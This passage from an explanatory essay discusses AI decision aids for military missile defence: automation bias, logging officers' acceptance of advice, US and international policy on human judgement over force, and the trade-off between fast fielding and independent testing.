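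The log must show which of the aid's recommendations were wrong, because an officer's acceptance rate alone doesn't show how well the officer spots mistakes. Suppose an aid makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. An officer who rejects exactly those 20 accepts 98 per cent of the advice, but so does one who rejects 20 at random and catches only 0.4 mistakes on average. The log should also record the officer's first judgement, what was on the screen and how long the officer took. If an officer accepts nearly everything within two seconds, a supervisor can then investigate before there is an accident.

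### Who approves an aid and who answers for it

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. According to NDTV, it requires reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Campaigners want a stronger standard of meaningful human control. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, so its wording may have changed since.

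A program that only drafts courses of action is not a weapon, so it seems to fall outside a policy on autonomy in weapons. The boundary is less clear in missile defence. Sycoiea appears only to advise if it recommends a weapon and a sailor types in the order, but it becomes part of how the weapon works if the sailor presses one button and the software sends the target to the launcher. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points to continuing disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means, and the definition could decide which reviews an aid has to pass.

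Leaving advisory software out of such reviews would be risky, because advice shapes a decision before anyone uses a weapon. A commander may judge a target carefully and still get it wrong because the aid has labelled a tanker as a warship. The test of human judgement should therefore include the information and options the commander receives.

NDTV reported that the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing the change. The guidance describes people initiating actions today and envisions future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

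The choice between a system that needs an officer's approval to fire and one that fires unless the officer objects matters most when the officer is busy. Thirty seconds of distraction could let a missile through under the first arrangement or bring down an airliner under the second. Automation bias is more dangerous under the second because doing nothing is enough to accept the machine's decision. A navy might reasonably prefer that risk against a large salvo, but it should choose the arrangement for each type of threat rather than for the whole ship.

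The guidance warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight. It makes commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, and for following the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever automated tools they use. An American soldier at African Lion took a similar view, telling CBS News anonymously that he would never be comfortable delegating decisions that were his to make as an officer.

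Making the commander responsible is a clear rule, but it isn't sufficient, because a ship's commander can't inspect a network's millions of parameters or discover a rare flaw that the developers kept to themselves. Kahn and colleagues point out that if official procedures tell people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from senior leaders' decisions rather than an operator's bias. A fairer division of responsibility would hold developers accountable for disclosing known failures, the approving authority for the situations in which it allows the aid, and the commander for using it outside those situations or ignoring a warning.

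Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 divide responsibility in a similar way for code that developers write with AI. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, developers remain accountable for the code, and a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Teams must also record which models and versions they used. The rules concern how teams write software, so an aid whose code passes every check could still give a commander bad advice. But version records would help evaluators know when an aid has changed enough to need new tests.

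International texts deal with automation bias more directly. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. That wording covers advisory software as well as weapons. A UN expert group on autonomous weapons included a similar measure in its provisional text of May 2025, which Kahn and colleagues quote. Neither passage specifies how much training is enough or what error rate is acceptable. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but an aid that leaves the decision to a person would not be one.

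### Fast fielding and independent testing

Supporters of fast fielding argue that delay can also kill people. A ship could be lost to supersonic missiles while an aid that would have saved it is still being tested. General Dagvin Anderson, who heads the US military's Africa Command, told CBS News that he found the idea of AI taking over lethal decisions "ghoulish". He still thought it would be foolish not to adopt the technology, because adversaries will and he didn't want to put his country at a disadvantage.

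ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a Pentagon order on defences against drones, which Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, signed on 28 September 2026. Under the order, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and officials who reject a request must sign an explanation. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a change creates new risk. If tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, officials will give interim or limited approval while the longer paperwork continues. The order doesn't cover advisory software, but the same arguments would apply to an aid for missile defence.

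People who want more testing can cite Hawley's conclusion from Patriot that tests must be more comprehensive and rigorous, and must cover the crew as well as the equipment. If a developer's test showed that the software classified 99 per cent of tracks correctly, Hawley would also want to know whether an inexperienced crew, cut off from headquarters, could spot the misclassified 1 per cent within a minute. Outside evaluators have less reason to choose easy tracks or an expert crew, and they can report a failure without endangering their own product.

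The two sides disagree mainly about which delay is worth accepting. Suppose an aid prevents one ship loss a year, but its hidden flaws cause one every ten years. Holding it back for six months of extra testing would mean losing about half a ship on average. If the tests lead the developers to remove the flaws, the navy then saves a tenth of a ship a year, so it takes about five years to make up for the delay. If an enemy can trigger the flaw at will, as people did with KataGo, fielding the aid early could be disastrous. Estimating either risk requires tests, so any argument for skipping them entirely would depend on their results.

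Testers had already found that Patriot misclassified aircraft, so telling the crews would not have required another long trial. This suggests that both sides could accept interim approval if the aid came with a one-page list of its known failures, practice on each of them, and a limit on its use until developers fix them. For example, a ship might use the aid immediately to rank incoming missiles, but require a separate check before firing at any aircraft whose only suspicious feature is that it hasn't answered an identification signal.
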